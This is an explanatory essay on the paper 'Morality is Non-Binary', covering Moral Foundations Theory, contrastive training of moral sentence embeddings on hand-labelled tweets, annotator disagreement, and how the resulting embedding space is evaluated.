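# Pluralist Moral Sentence Embeddings: the "Morality is Non-Binary" Paper by Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah

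## The argument against scoring morality from right to wrong

*Morality is Non-Binary* (2024), by Jeongwoo Park, Enrico Liscio and Pradeep Murukannaiah of Delft University of Technology, is a paper in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They object to systems that rate the morality of a text on one scale from right to wrong. They hold that morality has several components, and they built a numerical map of sentences in which texts about loyalty, for example, lie apart from texts about fairness. They report that this separation appears only after training on tweets labelled by hand.

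The work began as Park's 2023 master's thesis, *Constructing a Pluralist Moral Sentence Embedding Space using Contrastive Learning*, which Liscio and Murukannaiah supervised. The three then turned it into a paper, to which Park and Liscio contributed equally. It appeared in March 2024 in the Findings of EACL, a volume of the European computational linguistics conference.

The map is a sentence embedding space. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence as a point in space; here each list has 1,024 numbers. A neural network produces them, and its training moves sentences with similar meanings towards the same region. The usual way to compare two sentences is the cosine similarity of their embeddings u and v:

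cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. The denominator is the product of the two lengths. The value runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their value is 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so their value is 0. The paper's tables show the value multiplied by 100.

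Earlier researchers had mostly trained classifiers, which attach a moral label to a text. Park and colleagues preferred an embedding space because researchers can measure distances in it to study how moral labels relate to each other, and because other programs can reuse the embeddings for tasks such as text generation or topic modelling.

Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah take their list of moral components from psychology. Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), as set out by Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), holds that people judge by several innate concerns. They repeat the founders' analogy that human tongues share five taste receptors, and different cuisines please those receptors in different ways. The version of MFT in the paper has five foundations, each with a virtue and a vice, which makes ten moral elements.

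| Virtue | Vice | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | Look after others; do not hurt them |
| Fairness | Cheating | Treat people fairly and equally; do not exploit them |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | Put one's own group first; do not turn on it |
| Authority | Subversion | Respect authority and tradition; do not undermine them |
| Purity | Degradation | Keep sacred things pure; do not corrupt them |

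### Delphi and the moral direction

The best-known system that Park and colleagues oppose is Delphi, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained to judge short descriptions of situations in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. Delphi outputs "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's OK" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". It was trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments, which came primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, according to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). On situations held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time.

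The objection to a single score applies only partly to Delphi. Its outputs fall into three classes (positive, neutral and negative), which form a scale from right to wrong, but it also produces short phrases that distinguish kinds of fault. It labels throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meatball "rude". Delphi does not describe conflicts between values, although its designers know they exist. Jiang and colleagues give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where a norm against lying conflicts with a norm against hurting people one loves. A reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell that two norms conflicted or which one prevailed.

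The other work matters more to the paper because it sets up the experiment. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a moral direction, a single line through an embedding space that orders actions from "do" to "don't". They used BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia without moral labels.

They chose 54 verbs, some positive (congratulate, smile), some negative (murder, steal) and some in between. They put each verb into a set of question templates, such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?", and averaged the resulting embeddings, so that every verb had one point. Then they ran a principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the line along which a cloud of points spreads out most. They took that line, the first principal component, as the moral direction m. The moral score of any new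 phrase with embedding u is then its position along the line:

score(u) = u · m

They divided the scores by the most extreme one, which puts "kill people" at −1 and "killing time" at 0.4.

To check the scores against human opinion, Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online workers in ten countries the same 117 yes-or-no questions. They converted the answers to a scale from −1 (everybody says no) to 1 (everybody says yes). The correlation with BERT's scores was 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online workers. That is strong for a model that was not trained to make moral judgments, though even 0.79 leaves over a third of the variation in the human answers unexplained.

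The direction also depends partly on the choice of verbs. The first component captured 25.64% of the variance among the 54 verbs, which Schramowski and colleagues concede is rather low. When they repeated the procedure with random verbs, the share fell to 14.73% on average, and the correlation with human answers was moderate at best. The direction is therefore present in the embedding space, but knowing beforehand which actions people approve of helps a good deal in finding it.

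This is compatible with pluralism, because a space can have one direction that tracks overall approval and still separate care from loyalty in its other dimensions. Schramowski and colleagues report that the other leading components had little to do with do-or-don't judgments, but they did not look for care or loyalty in them. Park and colleagues ask whether pretrained embeddings also contain clusters for the separate moral elements or whether those clusters have to be added.

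### The argument in steps

"Morality is Non-Binary" argues that a situation triggers one or more moral elements, and that a person's judgment depends on how much importance they give each one. Two people can therefore agree completely about what is at stake and still reach opposite verdicts. A single score from right to wrong records neither their agreement nor the reason their verdicts differ.

Park and colleagues use immigration as their example. One speaker appeals to fairness ("Everyone should be given equal opportunities") and another to loyalty ("I worry about the preservation of our identity"). A person's position on immigration depends on which concern they rank higher.

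An example with invented numbers shows the loss. Park and colleagues give no weights, and their argument doesn't require adding values up. Suppose everyone agrees that an immigration policy scores +1 on fairness and −1 on loyalty. Anna gives fairness a weight of 0.8 and loyalty 0.2, while Ben gives fairness 0.2 and loyalty 0.8.

- Anna: 0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6
- Ben: 0.2 × (+1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6
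- Average: 0

A system that learned from both of them would score the policy 0, which matches neither view. It would give the same score to an action that nobody has a moral view on.

The data that Schramowski and colleagues collected show something similar. On whether one should eat meat, the Darmstadt students scored 0.0, meaning that about half said yes and half said no. The online workers scored 0.8, and BERT scored −0.6. It is hard to say which single value would be right. In slides for a talk on their paper, Park and colleagues use abortion to make the same point, and warn that teaching language models an average perception of morality can produce dangerous biases.

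The argument proves less than it seems to, because the problem in the example came from averaging the scores. A system that kept a separate score for each person, +0.6 for Anna and −0.6 for Ben, would report their disagreement accurately and still use one dimension. But it could not explain the disagreement or predict their views on a new case. We could not make a decent guess about Anna's view of a boss who hires his cousin from her score of +0.6 for an immigration policy, but we could if we knew that she puts fairness far above loyalty. I think per-person scores would be enough for a critic who cares only about representing disagreement, so the case for several elements rests on explanation and prediction.

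### What "binary" runs together

The word "binary" in the title covers three separate things: a yes-or-no verdict, a one-dimensional scale, and the view that there is only one basic value. The argument is stronger against some of these than others.

A pluralist has no reason to reject yes-or-no verdicts, since people with many values still have to vote for or against a policy. A later extension of Delphi also uses several moral rules to reach a single verdict. Jiang and colleagues combined Delphi's outputs with ten rules, including ones about killing, pain and obeying the law, and had a program find the most consistent overall answer.

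A one-dimensional scale is different from a yes-or-no verdict, and Park and colleagues' argument works best against the scale. Schramowski and colleagues themselves complain that a single binary label cannot distinguish lying to somebody from physically harming them, and they offer their graded score as the remedy. The score ranks the two acts but does not show that one is a matter of honesty and the other of injury, which is the gap that concerns Park and colleagues.

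The argument has much less force against the view that there is only one basic value. Park and colleagues attribute the pluralist position to "pluralist moral philosophers", but the work they cite for it is a chapter by Graham and colleagues, who are psychologists, in a series on experimental social psychology. Moral Foundations Theory describes how people judge, so a utilitarian, who thinks that only well-being matters in the end, can accept every finding in that literature and still hold that people who put loyalty first are mistaken. Inferring that there are several values from the fact that people judge by several concerns requires a further premise, which the paper does not supply. The engineering hardly requires that premise, because a system meant to recognise what people are arguing about has to follow the concerns they actually have, whichever theory of ethics is true.

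The pluralist approach still uses opposites. Its ten elements are a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations, so it replaces the single pair of right and wrong with five pairs.

The embedding also covers only the first half of the argument, because it represents which elements a text raises but not how much a given person weighs them, which was supposed to explain why Anna and Ben disagree. Liscio's doctoral dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), divides working out someone's values into identifying the values relevant to a decision, detecting them in text, and estimating how the person ranks them. The embedding space belongs to the detection step. To estimate the ranking, Liscio uses the choices people make and the justifications they give, and he gives priority to the justifications when the two conflict. He adds that rankings shift with context,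 so that a person who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. A fixed set of weights like Anna's is therefore also a simplification.

### The rival view: it is all harm

In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that moral judgment rests on a single concern, perceived harm, rather than on several separate foundations. By harm they mean an agent intentionally causing damage to a vulnerable victim. People perceive harm differently because they disagree about who is vulnerable and what counts as damage. On this account, the two speakers on immigration have the same values but perceive different harms. One thinks a closed border would hurt migrants, and the other thinks a community would suffer from losing its identity.

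If Schein and Gray are right, scoring morality on a single dimension is defensible, provided that dimension measures harm as each person sees it. The average across people would still be just as uninformative.

Pluralists have usually replied by citing acts that seem to hurt nobody. In a well-known example from Haidt's earlier research, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it, and many people call this wrong. Schein and Gray answer that people who condemn such acts do perceive harm in them. Pluralists can then object that this definition of harm is too broad. If it includes damage to a group's identity, to tradition and to the purity of the soul, then "harm" means nearly the same as "wrong", and we still need other terms to distinguish kinds of wrong. That seems a fair reply for text analysis, where the aim is to tell arguments apart, but it does not settle which account of the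 mind is correct. An embedding space trained on MFT labels cannot settle this either, because the labels are already based on MFT's categories.

Supporters of MFT have moved further from treating morality as a single concern. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues split fairness into equality, the concern that people get the same, and proportionality, the concern that people get what they have earned. Park mentions the split in the thesis when discussing a newer collection of Reddit comments, but uses the older five foundations because more research and a larger set of labelled texts were available for them.

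Using five foundations can group different moral views together, as the immigration example shows. "Everyone should be given equal opportunities" appeals to equality, while the view that a country should admit only migrants who have paid into the system appeals to proportionality. Under five foundations, both count as fairness, so the labels provide no basis for separating them in an embedding space. Park and colleagues' objection to a single moral score therefore applies, on a smaller scale, to one of their own ten elements. MFT's defenders can accept this because they never claimed that the list was final; Graham and colleagues set out five criteria for what should count as a foundation.

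### Description, advice and political profiling

Park and colleagues limit their work to descriptive ethics, the study of how people reason about moral questions. They do not offer the embedding space as a source of moral judgments or advice, and they ask for extra caution in sensitive areas such as law.

Delphi's designers also called their system descriptive, and critics had already disputed whether such a disclaimer was enough. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reject that description in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that to output "it's wrong" is to prescribe, whatever the designers intended, and that an average of people's judgments cannot replace the debate through which a society works out its ethics. The embedding space is much less exposed to this criticism, because placing a tweet near other tweets about loyalty does not imply approval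 or disapproval. It is harder to remain descriptive in some of the applications that Park and colleagues suggest, such as generating "morally-aligned language", because a program that writes such text has to favour some values over others, which requires somebody to make a normative choice.

"Morality is Non-Binary" also warns about misuse. Liberals and conservatives rely on different moral foundations, so a tool that detects foundations in text could help someone identify people's politics and discriminate against them. A single tweet shows which moral elements its author raised on one occasion, but not how much weight the author gives each one. This offers little protection, because a few hundred tweets by the same person would show which elements that person keeps coming back to, which gives a rough estimate of the weights. The paper proposes no safeguard, and its code is public.

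## How the embedding space is trained

Park and colleagues start from a general-purpose embedding model and adjust it with tweets that people have labelled for moral content. The resulting embedding space depends heavily on who labelled the tweets and which pairs of tweets count as similar in training.

### The tweets and their labels

The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC; Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) holds 35,108 English tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, Hurricane Sandy, #MeToo, and a set from earlier research on hate speech. Moral statements are rare even on these topics, so a random sample would have contained too few. For each topic, Hoover and colleagues scored the tweets by their similarity to seed words for each of the ten moral elements. They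 took the 500 highest scorers per element and added 500 tweets with scores near zero, which gives at most 5,500 per topic. The corpus therefore favours tweets that use words similar to the vocabulary of MFT, and probably under-represents tweets that make a moral point indirectly.

Thirteen undergraduates at the University of Southern California labelled the tweets after repeated training sessions. Between three and eight of them read each tweet, and about three in five tweets had exactly three readers. Each reader marked whichever elements they found or marked the tweet "non-moral". A majority vote decided the final labels, and a tweet could have several. If no label won a majority, the tweet was labelled non-moral.

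"Majority" here means at least half the readers. Most election tweets had four readers, so two votes were enough, but most Black Lives Matter tweets had five, so a label needed three. Whether a label was kept therefore depended partly on how many people read the tweet. Of the moral labels on election tweets with an even number of readers, 61% had exactly half the votes.

The readers often disagreed. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect), ranged from 0.16 for All Lives Matter to 0.38 for Black Lives Matter. Kappa tends to be low when labels are rare, and a version that adjusts for this ranged from 0.20 to 0.52. Some of the disagreement was intentional, because Hoover and colleagues asked for consistency but discouraged rules of thumb that would raise agreement at the expense of a reader's own judgment.

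Ten of the thirteen readers placed themselves on the liberal side and two on the conservative side. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, they averaged 3.67 for care and 3.55 for fairness, but only 1.86 for loyalty and 1.46 for purity. Someone who cares little about purity can still recognise an appeal to it, but may miss one that a religious conservative would notice. Hoover and colleagues thought ideology probably influences how people label political text, and they published the questionnaire results so that others could investigate.

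Park and colleagues acknowledge that English tweets on US topics perpetuate Western biases. They suggest applying a debiasing technique to the finished embeddings or repeating the method on a more diverse corpus. The second option is better, because debiasing cannot add moral views that were missing from the tweets.

Before training, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah removed web addresses, email addresses and usernames from the tweets, corrected common misspellings, expanded contractions and turned emojis into words. When a tweet appeared more than once with different labels, they merged the copies by a further majority vote. They then put 90% of each topic's tweets into the training set and kept the other 10% for testing.

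Slogans such as "black lives matter" remain in the cleaned text and may give the network a shortcut. Subversion appears on about 18% of #MeToo tweets but only 2% of All Lives Matter tweets, so a network that only grouped tweets by topic would also partly group them by moral element.

### The contrastive loss

The training method comes from *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021). It uses contrastive learning, which pulls chosen pairs of examples together in the space and pushes others apart. A formula called the loss measures how far the embeddings are from that goal, and training adjusts the network step by step to lower the loss.

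Unsupervised SimCSE needs no labels. It passes each sentence through the network twice with dropout, the random switching-off of a share of the network's units (10% by default). Because different units are off each time, the two embeddings of the sentence differ slightly, and they serve as the positive pair. The negatives are the other sentences in the batch, the small group that the network processes together. For sentence i the loss is:

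ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ′)/τ) ]

- hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the embeddings of sentence i from the first and second pass.
- sim is the cosine similarity.
- τ (tau) is the temperature, a number chosen in advance. A lower temperature magnifies differences in similarity.
- The sum runs over all N sentences in the batch, including sentence i itself.
- log is the natural logarithm, and exp(x) is e to the power x.

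The fraction is the correct partner's share of the total. If it is close to 1, the loss is close to 0.

The method relies on dropout, even though dropout seems to change a sentence very little. Gao and colleagues compared their models' similarity scores with human ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning. The correlation, multiplied by 100, was 82.5 with ordinary dropout and 75.9 when they made the second copy by deleting a word. It fell to 43.6 when they switched off the same units in both passes, which made the two embeddings identical.

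This loss has a limitation for moral content because each tweet's only positive partner is itself. If two tweets about loyalty land in the same batch, the loss treats them as negatives and pushes them apart, just as it would two tweets on unrelated topics. Tweets could be grouped by moral element only as a by-product of grouping by general meaning. A poor result from unsupervised SimCSE is therefore stronger evidence about this objective than about learning without labels in general.

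Supervised SimCSE works with triples. Each has a reference sentence, a positive to pull closer and a negative to push away:

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here hᵢ is the embedding of the reference, hᵢ⁺ that of its positive and hᵢ⁻ that of its negative. The sum covers the positives and negatives of every triple in the batch. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the positive sentence followed from the reference and the negative sentence contradicted it.

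Take a batch with a single triple and a temperature of 0.1. Suppose the reference has a similarity of 0.8 to its positive and 0.6 to its negative. Dividing by 0.1 gives 8 and 6, so:

ℓ = −log [ e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁶) ] = log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.127

If training moves the negative to a similarity of 0.2, the loss falls to log(1 + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.0025, about a fiftieth of what it was, and further training on this triple can barely reduce it. With the original similarities, a temperature of 0.05 would give a loss of only 0.018.

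Park and colleagues use batches of 32 triples, so the 62 positives and negatives from the other 31 triples also serve as negatives for each reference. If all 62 had a similarity of 0.2 to the reference, the two losses in the example would rise to about 0.25 and 0.15.

The formula ignores the labels on those 62 tweets. Harm is the most common moral label, and about a fifth of the tweets in the supervised training have it. A reference tweet about harm therefore shares its batch with about a dozen other harm tweets, on average. The loss pushes it away from all of them and pulls it only towards the tweet it is paired with. The pull from the labelled pairs evidently has to outweigh this effect. A loss that skipped tweets with matching labels would avoid the problem.

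### Building the triples

Choosing a positive is simple, because it must carry the same labels as the reference. The negative is harder, since MFT arranges its elements in pairs and a tweet can differ from the reference in more than one way. Park and colleagues use two policies, each on half of the training set. For a reference about harm and betrayal, the choices are:

| Role | Labels |
|---|---|
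| Reference | Harm, betrayal |
| Positive | Harm, betrayal |
| Negative under the "opposite" policy | Care, loyalty |
| Negative under the "outside" policy | Cheating, purity |

The "opposite" policy takes its negatives from the other half of each pair. They concern the same foundations as the reference, so the loss falls only if the embeddings separate virtues (respect for a value) from vices (its violation).

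The "outside" policy takes labels from different foundations. In this example the negative has one vice and one virtue, so besides separating good conduct from bad, the embeddings have to distinguish injury and disloyalty from cheating and from concern for sacred things.

Neither policy pulls together the two halves of a foundation, such as care and harm. Care and harm both concern suffering, but the triples match them only when a single tweet has both labels. If other care and harm tweets end up near each other, the cause must be the starting model or shared wording.

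Both policies first select negatives with more of the wanted labels. For the reference above, a tweet labelled care and loyalty is chosen before one labelled care alone, because both of its labels contrast with the reference. Each tweet can appear in only one triple, so suitable partners eventually run out. Park and colleagues then fill the remaining places with non-moral tweets until they have used every moral tweet. According to Park's thesis, where the first policy is called "within", the non-moral tweets serve first as negatives and in the last stage also as positives. Pairing a moral reference with a non-moral positive works against the purpose of the training.

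The 5,304 triples contain 15,912 tweets, and about 14,700 tweets in the training set have a moral label. Roughly 1,200 of the tweets in the triples, or about one in thirteen, could therefore be non-moral.

### Sizes and settings

Both training runs start from SimCSE models that Gao and colleagues had built on BERT-large, a larger version of BERT.

| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Supervised SimCSE | Unsupervised SimCSE |
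| Training items | 5,304 triples | 29,147 single tweets |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00003 |

The learning rate sets how far each step changes the network. Training only lightly adjusts an existing model. Two passes through the triples take about 330 steps, and the supervised training in the thesis took just over four minutes.

Besides their use of labels, the two runs differ in their starting models and training data. The unsupervised run uses the whole training set, about half of which is non-moral, whereas the supervised run leaves out some 13,000 non-moral tweets. Training the unsupervised model on the supervised run's 15,912 tweets would have isolated the effect of the labels better.

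Park and colleagues tried combinations of settings and kept the one that best helped a simple classifier predict the tweets' moral labels, so even the unsupervised model's settings depend on human labels. In the thesis, that classifier is trained and scored on rotating portions of the test tweets, so the test set probably influenced the settings too. The effect is likely small because the search covered only a few dozen combinations.

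### What the majority vote removes

In an example from Park's thesis, three people labelled a tweet that used the slogan "all lives matter" and said that "no single person deserves the cruel and violent acts" in the world. One chose fairness, one care and one harm. No label had a majority, so the tweet was labelled non-moral, although all three had chosen a moral label. A classifier's later prediction of harm therefore counted as an error.

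This is in tension with the project's objection to averaging away moral differences. It also reveals a gap in the argument for pluralism. Park and colleagues explain disagreement by the weights people give to moral elements, but the three readers of the tweet already disagreed about which elements were present. The trained space cannot represent that kind of disagreement because each tweet has only one set of labels in training.

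Park and colleagues concede that the majority label "reinforces the domination of the majority", and they propose training on all the annotations in future work, known as a perspectivist approach. This would need a different training scheme, because a triple requires a yes-or-no answer to whether two tweets match. If two of three readers see harm in one tweet and only one of three sees it in another, the tweets match only in part.

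Liscio and Murukannaiah have since worked on annotator disagreement. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) presents strategies for choosing who labels each text, meant to bring minority views into the data without everyone having to label everything. One strategy picks the available person who has most often given the rarer label, and another picks the person whose earlier texts least resemble the new one.

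They tested the idea on three datasets, including the MFTC. For the label care, a small model trained on every annotation scored 81.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, when the majority label counted as correct. It averaged only 51.2 when scored against each annotator's own labels. Agreement with the majority is evidently a poor guide to agreement with individual annotators. The model had already trained on all the annotations, as proportions, so the remedy Park and colleagues propose would not be enough by itself.

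Asking one annotator at a time with the rarer-label strategy raised the individual average to 61.6 but slightly lowered the score against the majority, to 78.5. Picking annotators at random gave an individual average of 61.1, so the careful selection added little. van der Meer and colleagues attribute the weak results on the MFTC to its small number of annotators per tweet. On a dataset of chatbot conversations averaging 73 annotations each, their method needed up to about 40% fewer annotations than training on everything. Three votes show only roughly how opinion divides, and no training method can recover the views of people who weren't asked.

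In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether annotators would disagree. They used arguments in which four annotators had marked the underlying values, using a different list of values from MFT's. Predicting each person's labels and checking whether the predictions differed gave F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. Training a model directly on whether people had disagreed gave 0.70 with BERT and 0.80 with Llama 3.1, a newer and larger language model. They also added a contrastive loss with triples in which the positive shared the reference's status as disputed or undisputed. This barely changed the average score, which was 0.71, but made performance more even across values. Such a system could flag tweets like the one in Park's thesis for more annotation before a vote discards their labels.

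The reason for a disagreement matters too. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a text lacks the information needed to interpret it, from polyphony, where the meaning is clear but several judgments of it are valid. More context can resolve ambiguity but not polyphony. The "all lives matter" tweet may involve both. It clearly condemns violence, which can reasonably count as care, fairness or harm, but whether the slogan is a sincere appeal to equality or a rebuke to Black Lives Matter depends on who wrote it. Khurana and colleagues surveyed 64 papers and found none that explicitly tested whether a model can distinguish the two types of disagreement. Training on all annotations would preserve the three labels but would not show why they differ.

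### Contrastive training with images

In *MoralCLIP*, Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025) apply contrastive training with moral foundations to images as well as text. They build on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared embedding space. They first trained a classifier on the Socio-Moral Image Database to predict the virtue or vice of each foundation in an image. The database's 2,941 images had received 820,525 ratings from 2,716 people. They then used the classifier to label images from two much larger collections, and used another model to generate the captions. This produced 15,000 image–text pairs, about 84% of them with machine-made labels.

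They keep CLIP's usual contrastive loss and add a moral term:

L = (1 − λ) · L_CLIP + λ · L_moral

The weight λ (lambda) sets the influence of the moral term, and their best model used 0.4. For an image and a caption from different pairs, the moral term is the squared difference between their similarity in the space, scaled by a temperature, and a target based on their label sets A and B:

target = 2 · |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| − 1

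The fraction is the number of labels the two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels across both. It is rescaled so that identical sets have a target of 1 and sets with nothing in common have a target of −1. An image labelled harm and betrayal and a caption labelled only harm share one label out of two, so their target is 0. Park and colleagues' triples don't allow intermediate values like this. A graded target could also reflect disagreement among annotators, if the overlap were calculated from the proportion who chose each label.

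Condez and colleagues measured retrieval by ranking items by their similarity to a given item and checking how near the top those sharing a moral label with it came. On mean average precision, where a perfect ranking scores 100, the original CLIP scored 42.06 for images and 38.73 for text, and MoralCLIP scored 71.68 and 61.77. A version trained on the same images and captions as MoralCLIP, but without the moral term, scored 42.39 and 41.00, so the gain comes from the labels. Condez and colleagues cite Park and colleagues as having found the same for text.

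The comparison supports the need for explicit labels more than the need for a person to label every item. However, the machine-made labels were unreliable for some foundations. In a check on 200 images, their agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.45 for care and only 0.02 for authority, where 0 is chance level. The human ratings behind the classifier were also averaged into single labels, which Condez and colleagues acknowledge erases variation in how people interpret an image morally.

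## What the trained space captures

Park and colleagues examine the supervised space through plots, similarity scores, a dictionary of moral words and a classification test. The main plot and similarity table use the tweets the network trained on, so they mostly show whether the training worked as designed. The held-out tweets and the dictionary are harder tests.

### The plots

Park and colleagues use UMAP to reduce the 1,024 dimensions to two for plotting. The method arranges the points on a plane so that nearest neighbours in the full space stay together. In the plot of the training tweets, each of the ten moral elements forms a visible cluster. The virtues lie in the bottom half and the vices in the top half, and the virtue and vice of a foundation tend to occupy mirrored positions. Non-moral tweets are spread throughout, especially between the virtues and the vices.

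The mirrored arrangement of clusters in the UMAP plot is only weak evidence that the space relates care to harm in the way it relates fairness to cheating. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) warns against reading distances between clusters in such plots as distances in the original space. UMAP can also produce false structures and split data into too many clusters when researchers misuse it, according to *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026).

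Park acknowledges in the thesis that UMAP cannot be the only evaluation tool, and repeats the plots with principal component analysis. This method projects the points linearly onto a plane, so any gap in the plot also exists in the full space. The gap between virtues and vices also widens after training in these plots, though less clearly than under UMAP. The separation of virtues from vices is therefore well supported, but the case for ten separate clusters depends on the numerical results.

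### Similarity between the elements

To measure the moral similarity of two elements, Park and colleagues take every tweet labelled with one and every tweet labelled with the other, compute the cosine similarity of each pair, and average the results. Comparing an element with itself shows how tightly its tweets cluster. These are the values for the training tweets, multiplied by 100:

| Foundation | Virtue with itself | Vice with itself | Virtue with its vice |
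|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | 81.2 | 56.9 | 27.6 |
| Fairness/cheating | 77.9 | 58.9 | 34.6 |
| Loyalty/betrayal | 65.0 | 58.3 | 27.7 |
| Authority/subversion | 68.7 | 57.9 | 37.4 |
| Purity/degradation | 79.3 | 46.5 | 22.4 |

Tweets about the same moral element are more similar to each other than to tweets about any other element, and the virtues cluster more tightly than the vices. Non-moral tweets do not form their own cluster. They are only slightly more similar to each other (30.8) than to care tweets (28.8), and less similar to each other than to betrayal tweets (32.5).

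The last column is surprising because every virtue is closer to its own vice than to any other vice, even though half of the triples push opposites such as fairness and cheating apart. The five matching pairs average 29.9, and the other twenty virtue-vice pairs average 14.0. The lowest value in the table is 4.7, between care and cheating.

Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the space has learned which virtue belongs with which vice. The starting model doesn't explain it, at least for fairness, which before training was almost as similar to harm (16.9) as to cheating (17.5). Shared vocabulary is a plausible cause, because complaints about injustice and calls for justice use many of the same words. Tweets with several labels are another, because a tweet labelled both fairness and cheating counts on both sides of the comparison. The training set has roughly 14,700 moral tweets, which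 carry more than 18,000 moral labels.

Some elements from different foundations are also close, although no triple is designed to bring them together. Care and purity have a similarity of 49.5, and betrayal and subversion have a similarity of 50.6. Betrayal's similarity to itself is not much higher, so the space barely separates it from subversion.

To find out why, Park and colleagues looked for words the tweets share. "God" appears consistently in both care and purity tweets, which they connect with religious language in the tweets about Hurricane Sandy. "Obama" and "protest" are common in both betrayal and subversion tweets, which they attribute to the politics behind the All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter hashtags. If they are right, some of the similarity reflects the tweets' topics rather than how the moral concerns relate to each other.

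*Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) reports label counts for each topic, which only partly fit these explanations. About two in five care labels come from the hurricane tweets, but only 56 of the 872 purity labels do. Nearly half of the purity labels come from the election. All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter together supply 14% of the betrayal labels and 18% of the subversion labels, whereas the Baltimore protests alone supply 41% of the betrayal labels. The word "protest" could come from the Baltimore tweets, so politics may still be the link, but the hashtags that Park and colleagues name can't account for most of it. Park and colleagues don't calculate the similarities within one topic at a time, which would show how much of the pattern is moral and how much is topical.

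### The division into virtue and vice

The largest division in the space is between virtues and vices. Two different vices have an average similarity of 35.6, while a virtue and a vice average 17.2. The ten elements are therefore not equally distinct, and half of the triples were designed to produce this two-way split. The result is awkward for a paper called "Morality is Non-Binary", but it doesn't refute the paper's argument, because the space also has finer structure among the virtues and among the vices, which a single scale from right to wrong would lack.

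A tweet that condemns a shooting is labeled harm, and one that thanks the rescuers is labeled care, though their writers may hold the same values. The split therefore does not separate approval of good conduct from approval of bad conduct, and it may reflect tone as much as morality, with praise and encouragement on one side and complaint on the other. Comparing the split with ordinary sentiment scores, which measure how positive or negative a text is, would test this.

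Park and colleagues also trained a version that merged each virtue with its vice, leaving five foundations and the non-moral label, so care and harm tweets could serve as positives for each other. Classification scores were almost the same as with the original eleven labels, although six might be expected to be easier to predict. The comparison is rough because, according to Park's thesis, the settings for this version were not tuned. The result is at least compatible with the idea that the network easily separates praise from complaint but is worse at detecting the concern they share.

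### Held-out tweets and dictionary words

The tweets that Park and colleagues kept out of training form similar clusters under UMAP, and their similarity table follows the same pattern. The paper's appendix reports an average squared distance of 0.77 between matching pairs of test tweets. For embeddings scaled to length 1, squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so this is a similarity of roughly 60 on the table's scale, compared with an average of 65 for the ten elements in the training set. The network has therefore learned more than the positions of individual tweets. But the held-out tweets come from the same seven topics and use the same hashtags and slogans, so they cannot show whether it has learned anything that applies elsewhere.

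Dictionary words resemble the training data less. The Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0 (MFD2.0) lists words that stand for each element. Park and colleagues embed each word and group the embeddings with K-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters, K. It starts with K centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these last two steps until the clusters stop changing. K-means does not use the words' element labels.

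They judge the clusters in two ways. The silhouette coefficient measures how well separated they are. For each word, a is the average distance to the other words in its cluster and b is the average distance to the words in the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The coefficient is the average of s over all words and runs from −1 to 1. A word with a = 0.8 and b = 1.0 has s = 0.2. Cluster purity is the share of words whose label in the dictionary is the most common one in their cluster. In a cluster of seven harm words and three cheating words, seven of the ten count as correct. Purity tends to rise with K and reaches 1 when every word has its own cluster.

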